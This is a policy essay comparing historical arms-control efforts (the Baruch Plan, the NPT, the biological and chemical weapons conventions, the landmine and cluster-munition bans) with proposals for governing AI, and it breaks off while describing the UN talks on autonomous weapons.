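After Hiroshima the argument had official backing. In January 1946 the UN General Assembly's first resolution set up a commission on atomic energy. Two months later a group of American officials and scientists, including Robert Oppenheimer, published the Acheson-Lilienthal Report. It proposed that an international authority own the world's uranium mines and run every dangerous nuclear plant. The proposal was meant to make verification easier. A plant that makes fuel for peaceful reactors can also make material for bombs,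 so an inspector in a nationally owned plant would have to guess at the owner's intentions. If no country may run such a plant, finding one is enough to prove a violation.

The financier Bernard Baruch presented a modified version to the commission in June. He added punishment for violators that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order: states would first ban the bomb and destroy all stocks within three months. In December the commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Soviet veto in the Security Council kept the plan from taking effect.

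The US and Soviet governments both said in public that the bomb threatened everybody, but their private decisions were less cooperative. President Truman wrote to Baruch in July 1946 that the United States should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure nobody else could arm. That month the US Navy tested atomic bombs at Bikini in the Pacific. Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build a Soviet bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke.

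Hatz collects several explanations for the failure, including the worsening Cold War, secrecy, domestic politics and unwillingness to surrender sovereignty. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work she covers, stress that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. The Soviet Union had some reason to think so. Under Baruch's sequence, it would have opened its territory and stopped its programme while the United States still had bombs, and the Americans would have known how to make more even after destroying them. Gromyko's sequence was no better for Washington, because it would have disarmed the United States before anyone could check on the Soviet Union. Each side wanted the other to carry the risk during the transition. A fairer plan might have failed too, since Stalin evidently wanted a bomb.

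Several authors in Hatz's review argue that AI lacks a Hiroshima, a shock that would create a consensus on the danger. Such a shock may not be enough to produce an agreement. In 1946 the great powers did not agree on how to control nuclear weapons, even though everyone involved had seen what the bomb did to two cities. The shock did widen the discussion. Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe, also in Hatz's review, describe 1944 to 1951 as a rare period in which influential people considered giving up a monopoly on the most powerful weapon in the world.

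### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

Twenty-two years later, the same two rivals sponsored a treaty to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Ireland had campaigned for one since 1958, and the General Assembly unanimously endorsed the idea in 1961. On the scale of position changes, that endorsement committed governments to little. The superpowers took several more years to agree on a text, and they did so for reasons closer to their own interests.

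*What History Can Teach* (Cameron, 2020) explains the treaty as part of a joint American and Soviet effort to preserve their own dominance and to stop others from dragging them into a war. Germany worried both powers most. Secretary of State Dean Rusk said that Moscow might treat a West German nuclear force as a cause for war. China's first test, in October 1964, showed that a poor country could build a bomb. A committee under Roswell Gilpatric, a former deputy defence secretary, advised President Johnson that if India and Egypt followed, it would be "unrealistic to hope" that Germany and other European countries would hold back. The committee feared a loss of American influence as well as a greater danger of war. Soviet officials began to express similar fears in public and in private.

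The obstacle to a non-proliferation treaty was an American plan for a NATO fleet with nuclear missiles and crews from several countries, which would have given West Germany a share in nuclear operations. Moscow would not accept it. According to Cameron, new evidence that India was moving towards a nuclear weapon led both sides to compromise in late 1966. Washington quietly dropped the fleet and instead gave West Germany a permanent seat on a NATO planning group. Moscow stopped demanding treaty wording that would have forbidden existing arrangements under which allied crews trained to deliver American bombs in wartime.

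In return for going without the bomb, states won access to peaceful nuclear technology and a commitment by the nuclear powers to pursue negotiations on disarmament. Cameron draws on research suggesting that both concessions were weaker than their reputation, because members could still sell civilian nuclear technology to countries outside the treaty and the disarmament article required no particular reduction. Matthew Harries, whom Cameron cites, thinks the treaty's language helped governments explain their "second-class" status at home, but that the real attraction for a decisive number of them was that their neighbours would be bound too. This is the simplest form of the shared-security argument, that a country without the bomb is safer if its neighbours also go without it.

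American protection made it easier for allies to forgo nuclear weapons. The United States had agreed to keep a large force in West Germany more or less permanently, and a German bomb would have put that commitment at risk. Washington also kept improving its own nuclear forces, partly to reassure allies that it would fight for them. The countries that gave up the option of building nuclear weapons therefore often had a nuclear-armed ally.

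Inspections nearly caused a separate crisis. In August 1967 the superpowers presented identical draft treaties with the article on inspections left blank. West German politicians and companies feared that inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency, some of whom might come from the Soviet bloc, would steal industrial secrets, while American and Soviet plants would be exempt. Chancellor Kurt Georg Kiesinger had already accused the superpowers of "atomic complicity". Under the eventual solution, inspectors would account for nuclear material, using instruments at selected points where possible, and would not study everything in a plant. West Germany and its neighbours could negotiate their inspections jointly through their own European agency. In December 1967 the United States and Britain also offered to open their civilian nuclear plants to inspection. These offers added little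 to security, since both countries could legally make bombs elsewhere, but they put American and British firms under the same burden as German ones. West Germany signed the treaty in 1969 and ratified it in 1975.

The bargain is a useful precedent for inspecting data centres, whose secrets are also largely commercial. Inspectors who only had to account for computing, as Baker and colleagues suggest, would be in a similar position to those who account for uranium.

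The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty had mixed results. India, Pakistan, Israel, Brazil and South Africa stayed out at first, and France and China did not join until 1992. In the 1960s Defense Secretary Robert McNamara had named eight countries that might soon build nuclear weapons. China, India, Israel and South Africa built them, although South Africa later dismantled its bombs. West Germany, Japan, Australia and Sweden did not. Nobody can say how many of those four would have built them without the treaty, because three of them also relied on American protection.

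The comparison with 1946 is closer than most historical comparisons because it involves the same weapon and the same main rivals. Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both gained from stopping further spread. It did not require either of them to give up any warheads. Stalin's death and the Cuban crisis had also changed relations between the superpowers since 1946, so this explanation cannot be complete.

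### Biological weapons

#### Nixon's decision

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and destroy its stocks, whatever other countries did. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, had argued for this for years and had advised his former Harvard colleague Henry Kissinger, by then Nixon's national security adviser. Meselson argued that the United States would gain most by keeping other countries from acquiring these weapons. It already had an overwhelming deterrent, and germ weapons could give similar power to states that could never afford a nuclear arsenal. An American programme would show others how to make them.

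The Nixon administration faced other pressures. In 1968 a nerve-agent test in Utah had apparently killed thousands of sheep, and critics at home and abroad were attacking the use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird wanted to end the biological programme, while the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep the option. Papers from the government's review list several reasons for giving up the programme, including the weapons' slow and unpredictable effects, the danger of their spread and their small value beside nuclear arms. Nixon's speechwriter William Safire recalled the president putting it more bluntly: "If somebody uses germs on us, we'll nuke 'em."

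American trials in the Pacific during the 1960s had suggested that biological weapons could be effective over very large areas. They were of little value to the United States because it had better weapons, but their effectiveness made their spread worrying. Restraint required giving up so little that a self-interested state would stop without waiting for its rival. This reasoning also differs from common security, since much of its force came from an advantage that the United States wanted to keep.

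#### The convention and the Soviet programme

Britain proposed a separate treaty on biological weapons in 1968. The Soviet Union insisted on dealing with chemical weapons at the same time, but it dropped this condition in 1971, and the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972. The convention bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but does not provide for inspections.

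Within about two years of signing the Biological Weapons Convention, Soviet leaders set up Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that hid a new weapons programme and went on to employ tens of thousands of people. Throughout this time the Soviet Union was one of the convention's three depositaries. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. The American biologist Matthew Meselson at first found this plausible, but in the 1990s he helped prove it false. Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had continued. Ken Alibek, one of its senior scientists, wrote after moving to America that he had assumed the Americans were cheating too.

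A government could thus sign the treaty and still expand its weapons program. American officials accepted a treaty they could not verify because they were giving up the weapon anyway. The Soviet Union, which had not settled on giving it up, could take the treaty's political benefits and exploit its own secrecy.

Richard Guthrie, who has reported on the convention's meetings for many years, judges the treaty more favourably in CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). He points out that biological weapons did not become widespread, though many people feared they would, and credits the treaty with a major part in this. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) compares the treaty to "a gentleman's agreement with diplomatic trappings". Both could be right if few governments wanted the weapons in the first place.

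#### The protocol of 2001 and the offer of 2025

In the 1990s members of the Biological Weapons Convention began negotiating a legally binding protocol that would require declarations and visits to laboratories. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001. American officials argued that it would not catch a determined cheat and would expose the secrets of biodefence laboratories and drug companies. The same trade-off between transparency and security arises here, in a field where vaccine and weapons plants need much the same equipment. That autumn, letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States. The US government still opposed the protocol, but it spent heavily on defences.

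The position seemed to shift on 23 September 2025, when President Trump told the General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". In *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, the chemist Fluegel (2025) urged the convention's members to worry less about the proposal's details and use the political opening.

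There turned out to be few details. *A very thin gruel, indeed*, a commentary on The Trench, a blog on chemical and biological disarmament, reports that the United States submitted no working paper to the convention's meetings that December. Instead, the United States held a lunchtime event with Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control. UNODA's *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), the flyer for the event, lists "What exactly is AI?" as the first topic for discussion. DiNanno suggested that AI could help states fill in their voluntary declarations, flag risky research and screen orders for synthetic DNA. He mentioned verification at the end of his speech, without connecting it to AI.

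Other states did not make it easier to follow up the offer. CBW Events' *A brief Meeting of States Parties and a chance for more consultations* (2025) records that Russian objections limited the annual meeting on the same day to procedure. The Jerusalem Post reports that the administration has also closed the White House biosecurity team and broken up other offices that dealt with biological threats.

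Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* argues that AI can help the convention's members collect and compare information, but cannot create a verification regime to which they have not agreed. Even if a well-developed system finds an odd pattern in a country's declarations, somebody still has to be allowed into the laboratory to find out what it means.

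Talks on strengthening the convention are close to an agreed text. At a working group session in August 2026, the United States questioned the words "legally-binding" in the passages on verification, and Russia and Iran had objected to parts of the draft in earlier sessions. But in CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026), Guthrie reports that delegates had provisionally agreed 93.5 per cent of the text by the end, including almost all the disputed passages on what future verification talks should cover. The last session is due to run from 7 to 11 December 2026. The group decides by consensus, and the Italian ambassador warned that the whole process "risks imploding" if it fails. Success would lead to further talks about verification, but not yet to inspections. The American offer of 2025 has so far not been followed by a change in position.

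### Chemical weapons

Governments banned the use of poison gas in the Geneva Protocol of 1925. Britain, France and the Soviet Union declared that they would no longer be bound if an enemy broke the rule, which turned the ban into a promise not to use gas first. Fear of retaliation probably did more than the promise to prevent gas attacks. European armies did not use gas against each other on the battlefield in the Second World War, although they had large stocks. Governments did use it against people who could not retaliate in kind. Italy gassed Ethiopians in the 1930s, Japan used gas in China, and Nazi Germany murdered people with it in extermination camps.

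The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention went much further, requiring members to destroy their stocks under international supervision and to admit inspectors to private chemical plants. By the time negotiators finished it, the leading possessors had lost interest in the weapon. A 1985 American law ordered the destruction of most of the country's older chemical munitions, and in 1990 Washington and Moscow agreed to stop production and make deep cuts. Iraq's use of gas against Iran and its own Kurdish population had meanwhile shown the danger of the weapon spreading. In May 1991, shortly after a war in which American troops had faced that danger, President George H. W. Bush dropped a demand to keep 2 per cent of American stocks until every state capable of making chemical weapons had joined. He also promised to give up the right to retaliate with gas once the treaty was in force.

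#### Industry and inspections

Chemical companies hosted trial inspections and their trade associations helped design the rules, even though inspectors might see valuable formulas and processes. The companies did not want the public to associate them with poison gas, and the treaty restricted trade in certain chemicals with countries that did not join. The American industry association warned that it could lose up to $600 million a year in sales if the United States stayed out. The Senate approved the treaty in April 1997 by 74 votes to 26, seven more than it needed.

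The inspections are a compromise. In 1984, as vice president, Bush presented an American draft that would let inspectors go anywhere at any time. Washington later retreated, as it did over missiles, and the final text lets a host cover sensitive equipment and negotiate what inspectors may see. A member can demand a surprise inspection of another member's territory, but none did in the treaty's first quarter-century. In 1994 the CIA's director, James Woolsey, told senators that he lacked high confidence in American intelligence's ability to detect violations, especially small ones. The Senate approved the treaty anyway. Coe and Vaynman's model would predict this, since a country would have gained little by cheating with chemical weapons.

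The Chemical Weapons Convention now has 193 members, according to TASS's *OPCW kicks off conference in The Hague* (2026). In July 2023 the United States destroyed the last of the stocks that members had declared.

#### Syria and Russia

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention under threat of force. After a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people in August 2013, the United States threatened air strikes, and Russia and the United States arranged for Syria to accept the convention. About 1,300 tonnes of chemicals left the country, but the Syrian government had not declared everything. Investigators for the UN and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which runs the inspections, found that it used sarin again in April 2017, in Khan Shaykhun. Russia vetoed an extension of their mandate. In 2018 the organisation's members voted by 82 to 24 to let it identify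 the culprits itself, a decision they could not have made under the consensus rule that governs the biological talks.

Russia, a founding member, has also broken the treaty. IDSA (2025), an Indian defence institute, reports a joint finding by Dutch and German intelligence that Russian troops in Ukraine use tear gas and the choking agent chloropicrin as "standard practice". Inspections and near-universal membership have not deterred Russia, a permanent member of the Security Council, from using banned weapons.

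### Comparing the cases

| Case | Who made the shared-security argument | What else was on the table | Value to the leading states | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | Scientists, then American officials | An American monopoly and a Soviet programme to end it | Very high | No agreement; Soviet test in 1949 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Ireland, then both superpowers | Alliance guarantees, peaceful technology, a vague promise to disarm | Very high, but they kept their weapons | Slower spread, with several holdouts |
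| Biological weapons, 1969–72 | Meselson and other advisers; Britain | Nuclear weapons as a substitute; anger over Vietnam and accidents | Low for the United States, higher for the Soviet Union | American renunciation; a secret Soviet programme |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Diplomats, with support from industry | Trade limits on outsiders; alarm about Iraq | Low by 1990 | Destruction of declared stocks; violations by Syria and Russia |

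People warned of a common danger in every case, including the one that ended without a deal, so the warning alone did not decide the outcome. It worked best where leaders saw little value in the weapon, or where they already had it and wanted to stop others from getting it. It failed where one side had the weapon and the other badly wanted it. The Soviet biological programme also fits, though awkwardly, because Moscow signed the Biological Weapons Convention but continued the programme.

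This pattern comes from four cases and should be tested on others. The 1972 treaty on missile defence and the 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles limited weapons that both superpowers valued. Lamberth and Scharre point out that such deals needed only two parties and applied in peacetime. The two sides were also roughly equal, so a limit did not lock either into an inferior position. Rivals may therefore agree to limit valuable weapons when they are roughly equal, but that condition is harder to meet than a low opinion of the weapon.

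Better relations between rival powers are another possible explanation, and the one Colin Gray would have preferred. It fits the chemical treaty, which governments completed as the Cold War ended, but fits the Non-Proliferation Treaty poorly. The superpowers finished negotiating that treaty while the Soviet Union was arming North Vietnam against American troops.

### Where AI fits

The closest parallel to these cases is the use of AI to make biological weapons. Leading states have little use for such weapons, and they fear what terrorists or a desperate government might do with them. At the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for agreements to ban this use of AI and for common standards for testing models (Hürriyet Daily News, *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules*, 2026). The United States opposed a global regulator at the same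 meeting and wanted cooperation limited to sharing good practice. Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, dismisses calls for such an agreement as "disconnected from reality".

The weak point of such a ban is carrying it out. The 1972 convention already forbids biological weapons however a state designs them, so a new promise by governments would add little unless it came with duties for AI companies and some way to check compliance. Half a century of talks on biological weapons has not produced inspections. The chemical treaty is a better model, since its members had to pass laws that opened private firms to inspectors. But some chemicals are easier to control than any pathogen. Vox's *Can a 50-year-old treaty still keep the world safe* gives the example of the nerve agent VX, which does not occur in nature and has no use except to kill. Viruses, by contrast, are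 all around us, and the same research can make one easier to treat or more deadly.

The chemical industry's support may not carry over to AI either, because its companies gave up products that they did not want to sell. A rule requiring AI firms to test whether their models can help with weapons would be similar, and some firms are asking for one, but a cap on their models' capabilities would restrict the product they do want to sell. Eoin McNamara adds that the experts who advise governments on AI have closer ties to commercial interests than nuclear scientists on government programmes did.

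A deal between the United States and China to keep the most capable systems away from everyone else would resemble the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and outsiders would likewise complain of a cartel. Chips can be controlled much as uranium is, because they are physical goods from a few suppliers, but trained models cannot, because anyone who obtains a copy can run it with far less computing than training it required. Lamberth and Scharre note that public equivalents of the text generator GPT-3 and the image generator DALL·E appeared within 15 months. The superpowers of 1968 also shared an interest in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons because both had secure arsenals. If China considers itself behind, it might see a non-proliferation deal as the Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan.

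Limits on the most advanced AI itself look more like the attempt to control nuclear weapons in 1946. Many armed forces expect the technology to be decisive, one country leads, and its main rival is trying to catch up. Governments would again have to settle who takes the risk during the transition, and this would be harder with AI. A state that passes a software inspection can install a different program once the inspectors leave, whereas rebuilding a destroyed nerve-agent stockpile takes time.

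Lamberth and Scharre see some hope in acting early, because governments banned blinding lasers and nuclear weapons on the seabed before their forces depended on them. For AI, that opportunity exists only in uses that armies have not yet adopted. They also warn that states unsure of a new technology's value tend to keep their options open. Between 1868 and 1938, the leading powers met more than 15 times to discuss limits on new weapons, with modest results.

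Biological weapons are the closest precedent for losing control of AI, though not an exact one. Nixon justified renouncing them partly by their "potentially uncontrollable consequences", and a pathogen that spreads between people can return to the country that released it. The United States could act on that fear unilaterally because it had another weapon to rely on. A state that regards advanced AI as its main source of future power has no such substitute. It and its rival would each need to believe that they might lose control of the system before anyone else could use it.

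## What public pressure achieved on landmines and other conventional weapons

Campaigners against landmines and cluster bombs relied mainly on a humanitarian argument. They said that these weapons are unacceptable because of what they do to their victims, whoever uses them, rather than that a ban would make governments safer. If they are right, a government should give up the weapon even if its enemies do not, so it does not need to inspect them or compare its gains with theirs. But the argument will persuade a government only if it cares more about the victims, or about its own reputation, than about keeping the weapon.

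Landmines suit this argument well because the victim sets them off, they cannot distinguish a soldier from a child, and they may still work decades after the war. In 2025 mines and other leftover explosives killed or injured at least 6,929 people, 84 per cent of them civilians, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026).

### The making of the 1980 convention

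The CCW, where governments now discuss autonomous weapons, grew out of an earlier humanitarian campaign. Mantilla's *Deflective Cooperation* (2023) reconstructs the convention's history from the archives of Britain, the United States, France, Mexico and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC).

In 1968, while American forces were dropping napalm in Vietnam, a group of mostly non-aligned states began asking the UN to consider limits on means of warfare. Sweden, represented by the diplomat Hans Blix, led the group with Mexico, Austria and Yugoslavia. The group later sought bans on napalm, landmines, cluster bombs and some types of rifle ammunition. Both superpowers thought conventional weapons essential to their security, but neither voted against the early resolutions or abstained. British officials admitted in private that they could not object to a humanitarian resolution that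 contained only principles. In 1971 they withdrew a rival text that left out weapons, because the Swedish-backed one had overwhelming support.

Mantilla attributes this caution to the Cold War. Each superpower wanted the good opinion of newly independent countries, and opposing a humane proposal would have given its rival a propaganda victory. Western governments also worried about their own voters. American officials considered moving the subject to a smaller disarmament committee that decided by consensus, but the Pentagon thought this feasible only if the United States was "really serious about it" and prepared to ban the weapons, which it was not.

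The sceptical governments therefore stayed in the talks and steered them towards weaker rules. This is what Mantilla means by deflective cooperation, and it has roughly five steps:

1. Supporters take a proposed ban to a forum where every state has one vote, and win so much support that open refusal looks shameful.
2. Sceptical states decide that walking out would damage them more than taking part.
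3. They slow the debate and move the detailed work to places where the majority's votes count for less.
4. They offer milder rules of their own, which look realistic after years without progress.
5. Both sides accept the mild rules. Supporters gain a foothold for later, and sceptics escape the pressure.

The resulting agreement is a face-saving institution.

The third step began in earnest in 1973, when Sweden accepted an American proposal that government experts discuss weapons separately from the main conference on revising the laws of war. Mantilla considers this the coalition's critical mistake. The expert meetings, held in Lucerne in 1974 and Lugano in 1976, drew about 45 delegations and had no power to vote, while the main conference had 125 delegations and could vote. The ICRC seems to have picked these cities to save money, but a British document gives another reason for avoiding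 Geneva, that Blix would find it easier to gather support there. Western delegations brought their own medical and military studies, and most of Sweden's allies had no specialists who could answer them. In late 1974 a Soviet delegate suggested to the Americans that the two sides coordinate their statements to keep the main conference from returning to the subject of weapons.

The Western group then began proposing rules of its own, because it feared losing credibility if it only attacked the Swedish case. Britain drafted rules on landmines, and the Netherlands drafted rules on incendiary weapons. Switzerland proposed banning weapons whose fragments do not show up on X-rays, which reportedly no state possessed. David Hughes-Morgan, a British negotiator, wrote in early 1977 that his side's ideal task was "to be thoroughly hypocritical", helping in public while making sure that the work made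 no progress.

The sceptics also wanted decisions by consensus. The formal rules allowed a two-thirds vote, but the sceptics won a gentleman's agreement to make every effort to avoid voting. This practice still lets a single state hold up the autonomous weapons talks.

The 1980 convention restricted the use of landmines, booby traps and incendiary weapons, mostly to protect civilians, and banned weapons that injure with undetectable fragments. It had no means of checking or enforcing compliance, and armies could keep nearly everything they had. Mantilla nevertheless treats it as a compromise in which the sceptics also made concessions. Mexico secured a review process so that the superpowers could not take conventional weapons back to a forum they controlled. A week before the talks ended, the United States dropped its refusal to restrict incendiary attacks on civilians in thinly populated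 areas, and the Soviet Union then had to follow. Concern for their reputations thus led both superpowers to make limited concessions.

This is a single case. Mantilla did not use Soviet archives, so the evidence on Soviet motives comes mostly from what Western diplomats wrote down. The evidence on Britain is far stronger because British officials explained the tactics to one another.

### Recognising deflection during a negotiation

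Observers of a current negotiation cannot read such papers. They can look for the same behaviour, but an honest government may behave similarly.

| What a sceptical state does | Example from the 1970s | Honest explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Supports talks but opposes any date or mandate for a decision | A weapons committee that could debate but in practice drafted nothing | The subject is not ready |
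| Moves the subject to a smaller expert body | The meetings in Lucerne and Lugano | The details need specialists |
| Calls the evidence inconclusive | Western studies of how much harm the weapons did | The evidence is thin |
| Offers to ban something nobody has | The rule on X-rays | States agree most easily before they depend on a weapon |
| Insists on consensus | The gentleman's agreement | Rules that military powers reject may achieve little |

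A better test is what a government does once supporters have answered its objection. If it wanted more evidence, it should shift at least a little when the evidence arrives, whereas a deflecting government tends to find another objection. Observers can also compare its proposals with its arsenal and purchasing plans. A government is probably deflecting if it only ever proposes rules that it already follows and that would not affect any weapon it intends to buy. This is not proof, because its existing practice might be reasonable.

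### The Mine Ban Treaty

In the mid-1990s campaigners raised the issue of landmines in the CCW's review process. The review ended in May 1996 with modest new limits, since the states that used mines most had to agree to them. That October the Canadian foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, hosted 50 governments in Ottawa and at the end of the meeting invited them back in fourteen months to sign a complete ban. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) describes the method as a partnership between campaigners and small and middle powers that deliberately avoided the UN's consensus forums.

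The process that produced the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty made it much harder for governments to deflect pressure for a ban. The governments that drafted the treaty already wanted one, and the final negotiations, in Oslo in September 1997, could be settled by a two-thirds vote. A sceptical state could therefore only join on the majority's terms or stay out. The United States sought exceptions in Oslo, failed to get them and did not sign. In December, 122 states signed. Members promise "never under any circumstances" to use, make, keep or transfer anti-personnel mines, even if an enemy uses mines against them. The treaty allows no reservations.

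The campaign also argued that governments would lose little militarily by accepting the ban. The ICRC's *Anti-Personnel Landmines* concluded that mines had had little or no effect on the outcome of wars since 1940, and senior commanders from several countries endorsed this conclusion at a meeting in Geneva in February 1996. Two months later, according to Human Rights Watch, fifteen retired American commanders urged President Clinton to ban the weapon, among them Norman Schwarzkopf, who had led the coalition forces in the 1991 Gulf War. They called a ban "not only humane, but also militarily responsible". Their argument does not depend on other countries giving up mines either, and Nixon had acted on similar reasoning when he renounced biological weapons.

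Other officers disagreed. *Military Leaders Oppose Bill Outlawing Anti-personnel Land* (Kozaryn, 1997) reports that in July 1997, 24 retired four-star generals asked Clinton to resist any moratorium on mines that destroy themselves after a set time. Serving commanders expected to need mines in Korea to slow a North Korean invasion until reinforcements arrived. Seoul is only 27 miles from the border zone. Clinton said he could not accept the treaty in good conscience, and a retired general told Time (*No Clean Sweep for Mines*), "He couldn’t take on the Chiefs." The military argument for a ban apparently worked best on governments whose armies did not plan to use mines in this way.

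### What changed in states that stayed out

The 35 states outside the treaty include the United States, China, Russia, India and Israel, according to Boursorama's *Menaces sur le traité d'interdiction des mines antipersonnel*. The American government still changed its practice. In May 1996, before the Ottawa meeting, Clinton ordered the armed forces to stop using mines that stay active until somebody clears them, as part of an American effort to seek a worldwide ban (Garamone, 1996, *Clinton Announces Anti-personnel Mine Ban*). In 1998 his administration promised to sign the treaty by 2006 if it found alternatives, but the United States never signed.

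*Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) reports that the United States afterwards used the banned mines in only one isolated incident, in Afghanistan in 2002. The country produced no new ones, became the largest funder of mine clearance, and transferred none until it supplied some to Ukraine in 2024. Stigma may explain much of this restraint, but so may the kind of wars the country was fighting. The Institute for Policy Studies notes that American forces did without mixed mine systems in Kosovo, where stopping tanks was an important aim, and concludes that the mines mattered little to American doctrine.

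The restraint was also easy to reverse. On 2 December 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a new policy that would let American forces use self-destructing mines anywhere, with commanders deciding when. Common Dreams' *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades as Casualties Surge* reports visual evidence that American forces may have scattered mines in Iran in March 2026. These were anti-vehicle mines, which the treaty does not cover. Stigma has hardly restrained Russia, which has used anti-personnel mines extensively in Ukraine.

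### Cluster munitions

A cluster munition scatters many small bombs over a wide area, and those that fail to explode remain a danger to civilians, like mines. In November 2006 the CCW's members could not agree to negotiate a treaty on them, so Norway invited willing governments to Oslo and repeated the Canadian method. In Dublin in May 2008, 107 states adopted the Convention on Cluster Munitions, which bans the weapon and requires members to destroy their stocks. MAG, a British mine-clearance charity, describes it as inspired by the landmine treaty.

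Britain had wanted to keep two types of cluster munition that it considered acceptable, but Prime Minister Gordon Brown gave them up in the final days of the Dublin talks. As a concession to America's allies, the treaty lets members take part in military operations with states that have not joined. The United States, Russia, China, India and Israel stayed out.

In 2011 the United States and other large producers backed a weaker agreement within the CCW, which would have banned cluster munitions made before 1980 and regulated newer ones. Around fifty states refused it, many because they thought it would make the newer weapons look legitimate. The earlier coalition had accepted a weak convention when it had nothing else, but these governments already had a real ban to protect, so a face-saving agreement was less attractive to them.

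American practice on cluster munitions also changed, but only for a time. In 2008 the Pentagon said that after 2018 it would stop using those that left more than 1 per cent of their bomblets unexploded. It dropped the deadline in 2017, and in 2023 the United States began sending older cluster shells to Ukraine. Russia and Ukraine have both used cluster munitions heavily since 2022.

### States near Russia leave

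On 18 March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland recommended leaving the Mine Ban Treaty. The *Statement by the Estonian, Latvian, Lithuanian, and Polish Ministers of Defence* (Poland's Ministry of National Defence, 2025) said their forces needed "flexibility and freedom of choice" because Russia had become more dangerous. Finland followed in April. The Baltic states' withdrawals took effect in December 2025, Finland's on 10 January 2026 and Poland's on 20 February. Lebanon has since joined, and the treaty now has 162 members.

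*Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (The National, 2026) reports that Poland intends to acquire almost 15 million mines and that Finland plans to start producing a million in 2028. Lithuania left the cluster munitions treaty in March 2025. Estonia, Latvia, Finland and Poland never joined it.

Ukraine is still a member of the Mine Ban Treaty but told the UN in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty during the war. The treaty does not permit this, and members rejected the move that December. Ukraine has since been producing mines, including some that drones drop. Its foreign ministry says Russia's use of mines gives the aggressor an asymmetric advantage. The ministry is objecting to a lack of reciprocity, which the treaty does not remedy because its ban applies under any circumstances, even when a member's enemy uses mines.

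Anti-personnel mines had not improved. ICRC's *Why Nordic governments must uphold the global ban on anti-personnel mines* (2026), by the heads of four Nordic Red Cross societies, quotes the Finnish government's own proposal, which said that the mines' military significance would be largely the same as before Finland joined the ban. It adds that military leaders in Estonia and Latvia had called the mines unnecessary shortly before their governments left the ban. A commentary on ReliefWeb suggests that the withdrawals were meant more to show resolve than to add a useful defence. That may be true of the Baltic states, but Poland's order for millions of mines suggests that it expects to need them.

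Perceived danger is not the only factor in whether a government stays in the landmine ban treaty. Norway also borders Russia, but its foreign minister, Espen Barth Eide, told Reuters that it would stay in to preserve the stigma against the weapons. Norway's border is short and Arctic, though, so the ban probably demands less of it than of Poland. The five governments that left had joined between 2003 and 2012, when an invasion seemed remote, and withdrew when it no longer did, as Colin Gray would have expected.

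Zaghloul (2026), in *Finland’s Landmine U-Turn Raises Questions About Its Global AI Control Push*, compares Finland's €100 million mine purchase with its campaign for global AI controls. The two policies need not conflict, because Finland would give up little under limits on the most advanced models. Its support for AI rules is therefore weak evidence of how it would treat a rule that affected its own defence.

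### Who gained

People in countries whose governments had little use for mines gained the most. Landmine Monitor (2025), the campaigners' own annual survey, reports that 94 members of the Mine Ban Treaty have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. Croatia finished clearing its mined land in March 2026. These gains did not require the great powers to take part, because a cleared field in Croatia is safe even if China keeps its mines. Civilians in Ukraine and Myanmar, where armies consider mines useful, gained far less.

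A treaty on autonomous weapons could follow this pattern. It would bind the states that joined, and public disapproval might restrain some of the others for a while, as it may have restrained the United States on mines. But a treaty meant to prevent a catastrophe caused by the most capable AI would protect its members very little without the few countries that build such systems. Campaigners would also find it hard to stigmatise those systems, because millions of civilians already use general-purpose AI at work, whereas they had no use for anti-personnel mines.

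## The United Nations talks on autonomous weapons

In 2013 a new campaign began seeking a ban on autonomous weapons like the one earlier campaigners had won on landmines, and the CCW's members agreed to begin discussing the subject. Those talks continue, and no negotiation on military AI has lasted longer. Since 2023 the General Assembly or its First Committee has also voted on the subject every year, so there is a public record of how governments voted while campaigners, UN officials and the ICRC kept making much the same case.

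### From 2013 to the 2026 deadline

The talks produced few commitments in their first decade. According to the United Nations' *Final report* (2025), members met informally from 2014 and set up a Group of Governmental Experts at a 2016 review conference to take over the work. In 2019 the group agreed on eleven guiding principles, which affirmed that the law of war applies to autonomous weapons but added no new limits. The next review conference, in December 2021, ended without a mandate to negotiate.

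In October 2023 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, and the president of the ICRC, Mirjana Spoljaric, asked world leaders to conclude a binding treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026. The First Committee approved its first resolution on the weapons about a month later. Later in November the CCW's members told the expert group to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", which left open whether the instrument would be legally binding.

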